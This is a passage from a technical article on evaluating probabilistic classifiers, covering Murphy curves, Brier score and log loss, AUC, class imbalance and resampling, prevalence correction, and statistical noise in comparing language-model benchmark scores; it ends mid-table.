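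Model A's curve is never above either of the others. If one model's curve is at least as low as another's at every threshold, it stays at least as low after any weighting of the thresholds, so the first model does at least as well on every proper score. It also does at least as well for every user who sets the threshold to match how bad each kind of error is. Model A therefore has the best probabilities for these ten cases, whether they are judged by the Brier score or log loss.

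The curves of Models B and C cross. Model B is better at thresholds below about 0.17 and above 0.75, and Model C is as good or better in between. Log loss puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than the Brier score does, so Model B has the better log loss and Model C has the better Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) points out that whenever two curves cross, one can construct two proper scores that rank the forecasts differently.

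### Solar flare forecasts

The four solar flare forecasts from the previous section include both situations. They cover 577 days, 30.3% of which had a flare of at least the specified strength. The American forecast, from NOAA, has a lower curve than the Korean one at every threshold, so it is the better of the two for any use. The Korean and Dublin curves cross. Dublin's is lower at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean one is lower above 0.50. The Korean forecast has a slightly better error rate and Brier score than Dublin's, but its log loss is infinite.

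A satellite operator who takes precautions at a 10% chance of a flare should therefore use the Dublin forecast, despite its worse Brier score and error rate. An operator who waits for a 60% chance should use the Korean one.

The Korean forecast's log loss is infinite because on at least one day the forecast gave zero probability to what then happened. One such day out of 577 adds only 0.0017 to the average Brier score and very little to the Murphy curve at any single threshold. But a positive case with p = 0 is a miss at every threshold, and log loss gives so much weight to thresholds near zero that the total is infinite.

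The contrast is sharper for stronger flares, which occurred on only 3.5% of 431 days. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared 17 forecasts of these flares. One, labelled NICT, gave only probabilities of 0 or 1. It had by far the best Brier score and the lowest Murphy curve at most thresholds, though not at very high ones, but its log loss was infinite. If its forecasters had reported 0.001 and 0.999 instead, every label at thresholds between those values would have stayed the same, and each wrong day would have added 6.9 to the summed log loss rather than making it infinite.

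### How AUC differs

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, also summarises performance over many thresholds. An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold changes. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so dividing all of Model A's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUC at 0.96 but raises its Brier score from 0.105 to 0.394.

For a calibrated model, AUC does have an interpretation in terms of costs. David Hand showed that

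AUC = 1 − E[R(s, s)] / (2π(1 − π))

where the average runs over the model's own scores s. A model that gives most cases a score near 0.02 is thus tested mainly at thresholds near 0.02, and a model with more varied scores is tested at other thresholds. Hand objected that the relative importance of the two errors then depends on the model, when it should depend on the consequences of the errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) likewise calls this distribution of costs undesirable.

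Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, defend AUC for users who don't take the scores at face value. They compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree, averaging the cost evenly over all cost shares, for three ways of setting the threshold:

| Method | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Threshold equal to the cost share | 0.328 | 0.231 |
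| Share of positive labels set by the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The decision tree has the better error rate (first row) and Brier score (second row). In the third row, the user labels a larger share of cases positive when misses matter more, choosing those with the highest scores. The naive Bayes model then does better, as its higher AUC (0.791 against 0.671) would suggest, and its loss is the lowest in the table. It ranks cases well but gives them poor probabilities, so it is useful only to someone who uses just the ranking or recalibrates the probabilities first.

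If two models are calibrated, the choice between AUC and proper scores matters less. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as often as their Murphy curves do. So if one calibrated model has a higher ROC curve than another everywhere, it also has a lower Murphy curve everywhere.

### Thresholds that no doctor would use

An even weighting includes thresholds that are irrelevant to a particular decision. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (2017), show how badly this can turn out in medicine. They imagine a condition that affects 20% of patients and is fatal if missed but easy to treat if found early, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Two tests are available, each giving only a positive or negative result:

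| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific | 50% | 95% | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

Doctors would want the sensitive test, since missing the cancer is much worse than operating unnecessarily. The sensitive test also has the higher net benefit at a 5% threshold, but the specific test has a far better Brier score. Even operating on nobody has a better Brier score (0.20) than operating on everybody (0.80). In these scores, a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0. Using the actual share of patients with cancer after each result narrows the gap between the tests, but the specific test still scores better (0.117, against 0.139 for the sensitive test).

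Assel and colleagues attribute the wrong ranking to prevalence, because most patients don't have the disease and the more specific test therefore makes fewer errors. The Murphy curves explain the ranking more precisely. Per 100 patients, the sensitive test avoids 9 misses but adds 36 false positives. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false positive, so the sensitive test is better at any threshold below 20%. The Brier score gives 80% of its weight to thresholds above 20%, where the specific test is better, even though no doctor treating this condition would use them.

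Flores and colleagues read the objection as a complaint about averaging over implausible thresholds. Assel and colleagues say they are "not making a general argument against the Brier score" and have used it when developing models. They object to using it to decide whether a test or model should go into clinical practice.

### Restricting the range

Flores and colleagues reply that the average can leave out the irrelevant thresholds. If the plausible thresholds run from a to b, the integral of 2c for a negative case with p inside that range starts at a instead of 0, which gives p² − a². If p is below a, the case is never misclassified within the range, and its loss is 0. If p is above b, the case is misclassified throughout the range, and its loss is b² − a².

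The same result comes from clipping the probabilities, which means raising any value below a to a and lowering any value above b to b. The average of M(c) over the range is

(1/(b − a)) × [mean of (y − clip(p))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²]

The second mean is what perfect predictions would score after clipping, so subtracting it gives a perfect model a score of zero. If a = 0 and b = 1, clipping changes nothing and the formula gives the ordinary Brier score. Log loss can be restricted to a range in the same way. These range-restricted scores are proper but not strictly proper, because moving a probability from 0.001 to 0.04 does not affect a score whose range starts at 0.05.

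Over the range from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific test 0.18, so restricting the range puts them in the order doctors would want. Flores and colleagues also repeated Assel and colleagues' comparison of prediction models in a simulation with a million cases, but this part is less reliable. The model they label well calibrated has a worse Brier score than a version that underestimates risk and ranks patients identically. With that many cases, a truly calibrated model would have the better score.

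Flores and colleagues applied the method to real breast-cancer data, using the range from 1.66% to 3%, which covers the competing thresholds for tamoxifen. They compared two logistic regressions, one of which used breast density as a predictor, with two versions of XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program. They modified the second version to focus on a 2% threshold during training.

| Metric | Logistic, no density | Logistic, density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% |
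|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

Over all thresholds, the modified model clearly has the worst Brier score and log loss. Within the range of thresholds that matters for tamoxifen, it has the best Brier score by 18% and the best log loss by 20%. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the limits of this range don't change the ranking. The ranking reverses once the range includes enough high thresholds, where the model's loss rises steeply.

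A doctor deciding only about tamoxifen should therefore choose the model with the worst usual scores. That choice would be risky if the hospital also used the probabilities for another purpose, such as deciding who needs a biopsy at a higher threshold, because the range-restricted score doesn't measure accuracy at that threshold. The other three models have the same range-restricted scores to the precision shown, so these scores don't help choose among them.

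### Choosing the weights

Someone still has to choose the range for a range-restricted score. Flores and colleagues suggest asking clinicians which thresholds are so low that the harm of treatment would outweigh any realistic benefit, and which are so high that no patient would insist on that much certainty before acting. Experts can usually answer these questions even if they can't name a single correct threshold.

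Without a specific use in mind, one option is to weight all thresholds evenly, but the result depends on the scale. The Brier score weights them evenly on the probability scale. Half of its weight falls on thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75, where neither error is more than three times as bad as the other, and only 9% falls on thresholds where a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. Log loss weights thresholds evenly on the logarithm of the cost ratio. It gives slightly more total weight to thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 than to those between 0.1 and 0.5, while the Brier score gives the higher range more than four times as much weight as the lower one.

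Selten's objection to log loss concerns these extreme thresholds. He objected to its harsh treatment of zero probabilities, and he also rejected the judgement that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of 0.1% and another gave it 0.01%, the second forecaster's log loss is higher by 2.3, while the squared error is higher by only 0.002. The difference between the forecasts matters only to people whose threshold lies between them, which means they consider a miss between about 1,000 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Few everyday decisions have a threshold that low, but a nuclear safety engineer's might.

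Hand proposed weights of 6c(1 − c), which put 69% of the total weight between 0.25 and 0.75 and so favour near-equal costs even more than the Brier score does. Later proposals centre the weights on the cost share that an expert considers most likely. Flores and colleagues prefer a plain interval of cost shares, because centring the weights requires the expert to also specify how widely they spread around that value, which is hard to do and to justify.

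The weights also have to reflect how much is at stake. The penalties 2c and 2(1 − c) always sum to 2, so the formula gives a decision at a threshold of 1% the same overall importance as one at 50%. If people use low thresholds for decisions about deaths and high thresholds for minor expenses, the low thresholds should get more weight than their share of users. Averaging net benefit instead assumes that a true positive is worth the same at every threshold and that only the penalty for false positives changes. The two averages are similar over a range of low thresholds. From 5% to 20%, switching to net benefit changes the relative weights by at most 19%.

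These choices affect the ranking of two models only if their Murphy curves cross within the plausible range, so it makes sense to plot the curves before choosing any weights.

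## How class balance changes what accuracy shows

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day that spring, he judged whether conditions favoured a tornado in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts the 2,803 forecasts into one table:

| | "Tornado" forecast | "No tornado" forecast |
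|---|---|---|
| **Tornado** | 28 | 23 |
| **No tornado** | 72 | 2,680 |

Finley's accuracy was 2,708/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Compared with always predicting no tornado, each tornado warning raises accuracy if a tornado follows and lowers it otherwise. Of Finley's 100 warnings, 28 were right and 72 were wrong, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than the constant guess would have. In one part of the experiment, the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of his 10 warnings were right, and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for the constant guess.

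The warnings were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of them but only 0.9% of the other forecasts. They prevented 28 misses but produced 72 false alarms, so they were worth having for anyone who considered a missed tornado more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Comparing accuracy with a constant guess

The best constant guess labels every case as the larger class, and its accuracy is the larger of π and 1 − π. This majority-class baseline is 50% when the classes are equal and 99% when 1% of cases are positive. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the prevalence. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* mentions an extensive machine-learning analysis that reached an accuracy of 0.97 on data where the larger class made up 0.98 of the cases.

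When positives are the smaller class, a classifier beats the baseline only if more than half of its positive labels are right:

π × sensitivity > (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

When positives are rare, it is hard for a test to be more accurate than always predicting negative. At a prevalence of 10%, a test that finds every positive case needs a specificity above 88.9% to do so. At 1%, it needs a specificity above about 99%. A screening test can be less accurate than this baseline and still save lives, because accuracy counts a missed case as no worse than a false alarm.

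### Prevalence can reverse a ranking

Prevalence also affects which of two classifiers is more accurate. Suppose Model D has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and Model E has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. If those figures stay the same in every population, the accuracies are:

| Prevalence | Model D | Model E | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.805 | 0.933 | 0.950 |
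| 20% | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| 33.3% | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.775 | 0.500 |

Model D correctly identifies 30 more of every 100 positives than Model E, but produces 15 more false alarms per 100 negatives. The two models are equally accurate when negatives are twice as common as positives, at a prevalence of 1/3. Model D is more accurate above that prevalence and less accurate below it. In general, the prevalence at which two such models are equally accurate is the difference in specificity divided by the sum of the differences in sensitivity and specificity, here 0.15/0.45.

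Comparing accuracy figures from different places is risky because of the same arithmetic. Model E's accuracy is almost 16 points higher at a clinic where 5% of patients are ill than at one where half are, though it classifies every patient the same way. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* concludes that direct comparisons of accuracy between samples with different prevalences are generally not meaningful.

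### Useful models that never exceed 0.5

When positives are rare, even a well-calibrated model may give no case a probability above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, it then labels every case negative and has the same accuracy as always guessing negative.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be to get past 0.5. It says that

odds after seeing the features = odds before × likelihood ratio

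where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common those features are among positives than among negatives. At a prevalence of 1% the odds start at 1 to 99, so p exceeds 0.5 only for features that are more than 99 times as common among positives. Few medical measurements separate people that sharply.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated patients from a logistic model with an AUC of about 0.75 and fitted logistic regressions to the data. When 1% of patients had the event, the median sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 was 0% and the median specificity was 100%. A rough calculation for such a population suggests that fewer than one person in a million has a true risk above 50%. The model can still be useful, but accuracy at 0.5 does not reflect this. The tenth of people with the highest risk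 includes about 37% of those who go on to have the event, so a clinic that can examine only one person in ten would find nearly four times as many cases by using the model as by choosing at random.

The problem is milder at a higher prevalence but doesn't disappear. In the same work, van den Goorbergh and colleagues built a model of ovarian cancer risk from data in which 20% of the women had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 0.5, its specificity was 96% and its sensitivity 31%, so it missed more than two thirds of the cancers. These figures imply an accuracy of about 82%, three points above the constant guess.

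### Balanced accuracy and its threshold

One remedy is to weight the two classes equally, whatever their size. Balanced accuracy does this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so every constant guess scores 0.5. Within months of Finley's paper, the philosopher Charles Peirce proposed an equivalent measure, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Finley's forecasts score 0.523 on Peirce's measure, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.76. Murphy traces how later forecasters rediscovered the measure under new names, including "true skill statistic".

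Maximising balanced accuracy requires a different threshold from maximising accuracy. In a sample of n cases, one more true positive raises sensitivity by 1/(πn), and one more true negative raises specificity by 1/((1 − π)n). For a case with calibrated probability p, a positive label therefore adds more on average than a negative one when

p / π > (1 − p) / (1 − π)

which simplifies to p > π. The best threshold is the prevalence itself: 0.2 for the ovarian data and 0.01 for an event that affects one person in a hundred.

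A threshold equal to the prevalence π implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − π)/π false positives. That ratio is 4 at a prevalence of 20% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. For Finley's tornadoes it is 54, far above the 2.6 at which his warnings became worthwhile.

Balanced accuracy has two merits. A model can't get a high score by ignoring the rare class, and the score doesn't depend on how many positives the researchers recruited, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the table above, Model D has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and Model E has 0.775 at every prevalence.

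The weakness of balanced accuracy is that prevalence sets the error costs, so they suit a particular decision only by chance. If one region has ten times as many cases of a disease as another, a missed case lowers balanced accuracy much more in the region where the disease is rarer, even though the illness is the same.

The measure can also make frequent false alarms look harmless. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's version approaches sensitivity alone when events are rare. If Finley had given another 72 false alarms, 16% of his warnings would have been right instead of 28%, but Peirce's measure would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497.

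### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

A model built in one population will usually give the wrong probabilities in a population with a different prevalence. If only the prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule provides an exact correction. The likelihood ratio for each set of features stays the same, so only the starting odds need replacing. Let π be the prevalence where the model was built and π′ the prevalence where someone wants to use it. Then

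p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For a model built on equal numbers of positives and negatives, the last denominator is 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.01 at a prevalence of 1%, because evidence that favours neither class leaves a person at the average risk. Higher probabilities also fall a long way:

| p from a model built at 50% | Corrected for 10% | Corrected for 1% |
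|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Someone who wants only labels can move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. At a prevalence of 1%, a threshold of 0.99 on the original probabilities gives the same labels as a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected ones.

The correction assumes that positive cases look the same in both populations, and that negative cases do too. Statisticians call this label shift. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, the assumption is reasonable when the condition causes the features, as when a disease becomes more common but still produces the same symptoms.

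The assumption fails when the features cause the outcome. Suppose heart attacks are more common in one town only because its residents are older. A model that already uses age may give correct probabilities in both towns, and adjusting them for prevalence would count the age difference twice. The assumption also fails if most tumours at a hospital are advanced while those found by a screening programme are early, because sensitivity changes when the positive cases differ.

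### What a 50/50 test set can show

Researchers often test a classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives. On such a set, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and always guessing the same class scores 50%. This design also requires fewer people when a disease is rare, since a random sample of the population would need thousands to include enough patients.

Under label shift, a balanced test set gives fair estimates of sensitivity, specificity and AUC, but not of the share of positive labels that will be correct in use. If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, 90% of its positive labels are correct on a balanced test set. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, it finds 9 of the 10 positives and wrongly flags 99 others, so only 8% of its positive labels are correct. Accuracy is 90% in both settings, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

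A balanced test also cannot show which model will be more accurate in use. It would favour Model D over Model E, even though Model E makes fewer errors at any prevalence below a third. To estimate deployment accuracy, an analyst can weight the test cases to match the expected mix. Each positive case gets a weight of π′/π, and each negative case a weight of (1 − π′)/(1 − π). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* combines these weights with the corrected probabilities, which also adjusts the predicted labels to the new prevalence.

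A study of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, shows how much the threshold matters when the training and test sets have different class mixes. TabPFN takes labelled rows as part of its input and predicts new rows without any further training. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, gave it between 100 and 1,000 labelled rows from each of 11 datasets, with 5% to 30% of the rows positive. Every test set had 500 cases from each class. They compared the default threshold with t = π and with three ways of balancing the labelled rows:

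| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.710 | 0.446 |
| Threshold of π | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| Discarding majority rows | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Adding synthetic minority rows | 0.691 | 0.407 |
| Repeating minority rows | 0.621 | 0.259 |

Changing the threshold gave the best balanced accuracy and needed no change to the data. Discarding rows did almost as well and reduced the computation needed for predictions, which in TabPFN grows with the square of the number of labelled rows. Repeating rows did worse than leaving the data unchanged, which McDowell and colleagues attribute to the network fitting the repeated points too closely. On one dataset, numerai28.6, no method got much above 0.50, because the scores barely separated the classes and changing the threshold can't improve that separation.

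McDowell and colleagues describe TabPFN as biased towards the majority class when the labelled rows are unbalanced. But they measured this on balanced test sets, where even a model perfectly calibrated for a prevalence of 10% would look biased. The prevalence correction predicts the whole pattern. If π is the prevalence in the labelled rows, correcting probabilities from π to 50% turns p = π into 0.5, so using π as the threshold is the same as correcting for the test set's class mix and then using the default threshold.

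The gain came with a loss of accuracy on the majority class, which balanced accuracy partly hides. The averages in the table imply that this loss was about 12 points or more. If the same averages held in a population with 10% positives, overall accuracy would fall from about 92% to 84% or less. That trade is worthwhile if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad.

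### Resampling the training data

Many analysts treat class imbalance as a defect in the training data and rebalance the classes before fitting a model. Random undersampling discards cases from the larger class, and random oversampling repeats cases from the smaller one. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new cases of the smaller class at points between existing ones. All three usually raise sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5, which makes them look effective.

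Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested whether rebalancing the data does anything that a lower threshold wouldn't. In the ovarian cancer data, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing, so the models ranked the women about equally well. Rebalancing the data and lowering the threshold to the prevalence also had similar effects on the predicted labels, with sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%.

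Rebalancing did, however, make the models greatly overstate the risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the calibration intercept, the constant that would make a model's average prediction right if added to its log-odds. It was about 0.05 for the models fitted to the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing. The prevalence correction predicts almost exactly this error, since moving from 19.2% positives in the training data to 50% should raise every log-odds by 1.44.

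As a result, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so operating on nobody would have been better than following them. In the simulations, refitting the intercept on the original data removed nearly all of the average error. But undersampling often lowered the AUC as well, which changing the intercept cannot fix. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, undersampling left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without.

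These results came from logistic regression, and later work extended them to other kinds of model. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models for ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the class balance of the training data. None of the three methods systematically improved AUC, whose typical change ranged from −0.002 to −0.01. Brier scores typically worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. The results for XGBoost, predicting undiagnosed diabetes in a population where 4% have it, show how little AUC reveals about this:

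| Training data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| Random oversampling | 0.83 | 0.162 |
| Random undersampling | 0.83 | 0.184 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 |

At that prevalence, predicting a probability of 4% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.04. Two of the rebalanced models therefore scored several times worse than a constant forecast, though they ranked people as well as the original model did.

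The one clear exception on AUC was a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, with 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. A hospital that needed only a ranking might accept the worse Brier score, or recalibrate the model afterwards.

Recalibration may not fully repair the damage. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which standard recalibration didn't always work. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is more optimistic. Across five datasets and two kinds of tree model, SMOTE raised the expected calibration error from 0.052 to 0.061, and undersampling raised it to 0.186. Platt scaling after SMOTE lowered it to 0.021. But Liu didn't report Platt scaling for models trained on the original data, so the low figure may reflect the benefit of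 recalibrating any tree model.

Liu also found that the prevalence formula corrects for undersampling but not for SMOTE. This fits the theory, because discarding negatives at random changes only the class proportions. SMOTE adds new positives where there were none, which changes the distribution of positive cases and therefore the likelihood ratios.

Another of Liu's conclusions is doubtful. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes most of this to the size of the training set, about 50 cases, because a model trained on a balanced random subsample of that size was just as badly calibrated. But a balanced random subsample is what undersampling produces, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and class balance. A subsample of 50 cases with the original class mix might have separated them,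 though it would usually have contained at most two positives.

Researchers who promote SMOTE have rarely checked for such problems. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) searched the full texts of 76 papers for the Brier score, the expected calibration error and calibration plots, and found that none used any of these to evaluate a method. Results reported only as F1 or AUC can't show the harm, since SMOTE slightly raised both in Liu's experiments.

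### How the best threshold drifts as positives become rarer

Even without rebalancing, a threshold that suits one prevalence may not suit another. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) measured this with a model that predicts serious payment problems among borrowers. Of the 45,000 borrowers in the test data, 6.64% had such problems. Nikolopoulos removed some of these borrowers at random to create test sets with lower prevalences, down to 0.1%, and searched for the best threshold in 500 random resamples of each set.

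The model's scores stayed fixed throughout, so probabilities that suited a prevalence of 6.64% became far too high at 0.1%. For a model that was calibrated at the start, the formulas above give the best thresholds before and after the change:

| Aim | Scores at 6.64% | Same scores at 0.1% | Corrected probabilities at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Lowest cost if a miss costs 20 times as much | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
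| Highest balanced accuracy | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

When the error costs are fixed, the threshold needs to move only because the scores still reflect the old prevalence. If the probabilities are corrected for the new prevalence, the threshold can stay the same. With balanced accuracy, the best threshold on the uncorrected scores stays the same, because the metric's implied costs change with prevalence and exactly offset the change that correction would make to the scores.

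Nikolopoulos reports that the best threshold for balanced accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.19, on either side of the predicted 0.07, and attributes this drift to prevalence. But in Nikolopoulos's own derivation, the best threshold is where positives and negatives have equal score densities, and that point doesn't depend on prevalence. Chance is a more likely explanation, because the test set with the lowest prevalence had only 42 positives.

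The drift was much larger for F1, whose best threshold ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, and for the Matthews correlation coefficient, whose best threshold ranged from 0.07 to 0.71. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between predicted and true labels, coded as 0 or 1. The movement is real for these two metrics, because as positives become rarer, false positives make up a growing share of the positive predictions at a given threshold, and raising the threshold reduces that share.

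As positives become rarer, however, the best F1 threshold rises on the old scores but falls on the corrected probabilities. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an old score of 0.71 corresponds to a corrected probability of only 3.3%. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best F1 threshold for calibrated probabilities is half the highest F1 the model can reach. That maximum falls as positives become rarer, so the threshold on the corrected probabilities falls too.

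Fixing the threshold at 0.5 removes the need to search for one, but model rankings can still depend on how the data is split. Canay (2026), in *SoftMCC*, ranked candidate models on 18 imbalanced classification tasks, using 12 different splits of the data. Rankings by the Matthews coefficient at 0.5 varied more between splits than rankings by a version that uses the probabilities directly. Choosing models by the more stable rankings did not improve performance on the test data.

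Nikolopoulos recommends avoiding F1 and the Matthews coefficient for rare events and proposes this score instead:

sensitivity / (α × (1 − specificity) + 1 − α)

The user sets α between 0 and 1 to express how much false alarms matter. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so the best threshold on fixed scores should not change with prevalence. In the credit data, the best threshold averaged between 1% and 4%, depending on α. Its absolute range was much narrower than the F1 threshold's, but relative to its average it varied about as much.

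A stable threshold on fixed scores is an advantage only if a miss does more harm as events become rarer. Nikolopoulos argues that this is true in some fields, such as monitoring systemic risk in finance, where missing a single important event can do far more damage than a fixed cost per miss would imply. The argument may hold there, but it doesn't apply to most medical decisions. A missed tumour, for example, does the same harm however few people have one. For those decisions, it is better to correct the probabilities for the new prevalence and keep the threshold set by the relative harms of misses and false alarms.

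## Sampling noise and sudden jumps in accuracy

A test set is a sample, so a model's accuracy on it will differ somewhat from its accuracy on the whole population of cases. The typical size of that difference depends on the number of test cases.

### The standard error of accuracy

If a model labels a share a of n independent cases correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

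For an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 cases, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 2.5 points, so it runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Halving its width takes four times as many cases.

Many tests of language models contain groups of related questions, which breaks the assumption of independence. MGSM, for example, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treated the ten versions of each problem as one cluster and got a standard error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

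The formula also fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that it usually makes error bars much too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. For Model A, which got 8 of 10 cases right, the formula gives an interval from 55% to 105%. For a model that got all ten right, it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is 49% to 94% for Model A and 72% to 100% for the perfect score.

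### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose Model F gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and Model G gets 830. If the models had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_F² + SE_G²), or 1.74 points. The 95% interval for Model G's lead would run from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

If both models labelled the same 1,000 cases, a more sensitive comparison is possible. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy, so only the cases on which one model is right and the other wrong matter. Let u be the number that only Model F gets right and v the number that only Model G gets right. McNemar's test, in the form given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), uses the statistic

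χ² = (|u − v| − 1)² / (u + v)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If u is 65 and v is 95, the statistic is 29²/160, or 5.3, and equally accurate models would differ this much only about 2% of the time. The result depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If the errors were unrelated, models with the same two accuracies would typically have about 302 disagreements, and the statistic would be 2.8.

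An exact version of the test is safer when disagreements are few. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, uses a version that assumes either model is equally likely to be right in each disagreement. Under this test, two models that disagree on fewer than six cases cannot differ significantly at the 5% level, however large the test set.

In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a 268-question test of research agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1%, Gemini Flash 18.4% and GPT-5.2 10.6%. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 was highly significant under McNemar's test, but a gap as large as its lead over Gemini would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two models were equally accurate.

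*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the paired difference in accuracy is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. Two models that score about 80% on the same 1,000 cases therefore usually need to differ by about 2.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

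Language models add another source of noise because they often sample their answers at random, so they may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that for two models with accuracies near 50% to be distinguished from noise, their scores must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one that also averages over many answers.

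### The cost of reducing probabilities to right or wrong

Accuracy ignores how far each probability is from the threshold, and losing this information makes it harder to tell models apart. This is how a model without an important predictor could have higher accuracy than one that included it in Harrell's simulation.

The loss can be large. Suppose half of all cases have a 90% chance of being positive and the other half a 40% chance. One model reports these probabilities, while another gives every case 65%. Their expected accuracies are 75% and 65%. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level, a paired comparison needs about

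n = 7.85 × (variance of the per-case difference) / (mean difference)²

cases. That comes to 385 for accuracy but only about 85 for the Brier score or log loss. If the second half of the cases had a 60% chance instead, and the cruder model gave every case 75%, both models would label everything positive. No number of cases would then reveal a difference in accuracy, while either proper score would need about 230 or fewer.

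Proper scores don't always need fewer cases than accuracy to tell two models apart, because a few extreme values can dominate log loss. Suppose one model is right on 90% of cases and another on 85%, with unrelated errors. Both give the true class a probability of 0.8 when they are right and 0.2 when they are wrong, except on 1% of cases, where each gives the true class a probability of one in a million.

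| Comparison | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
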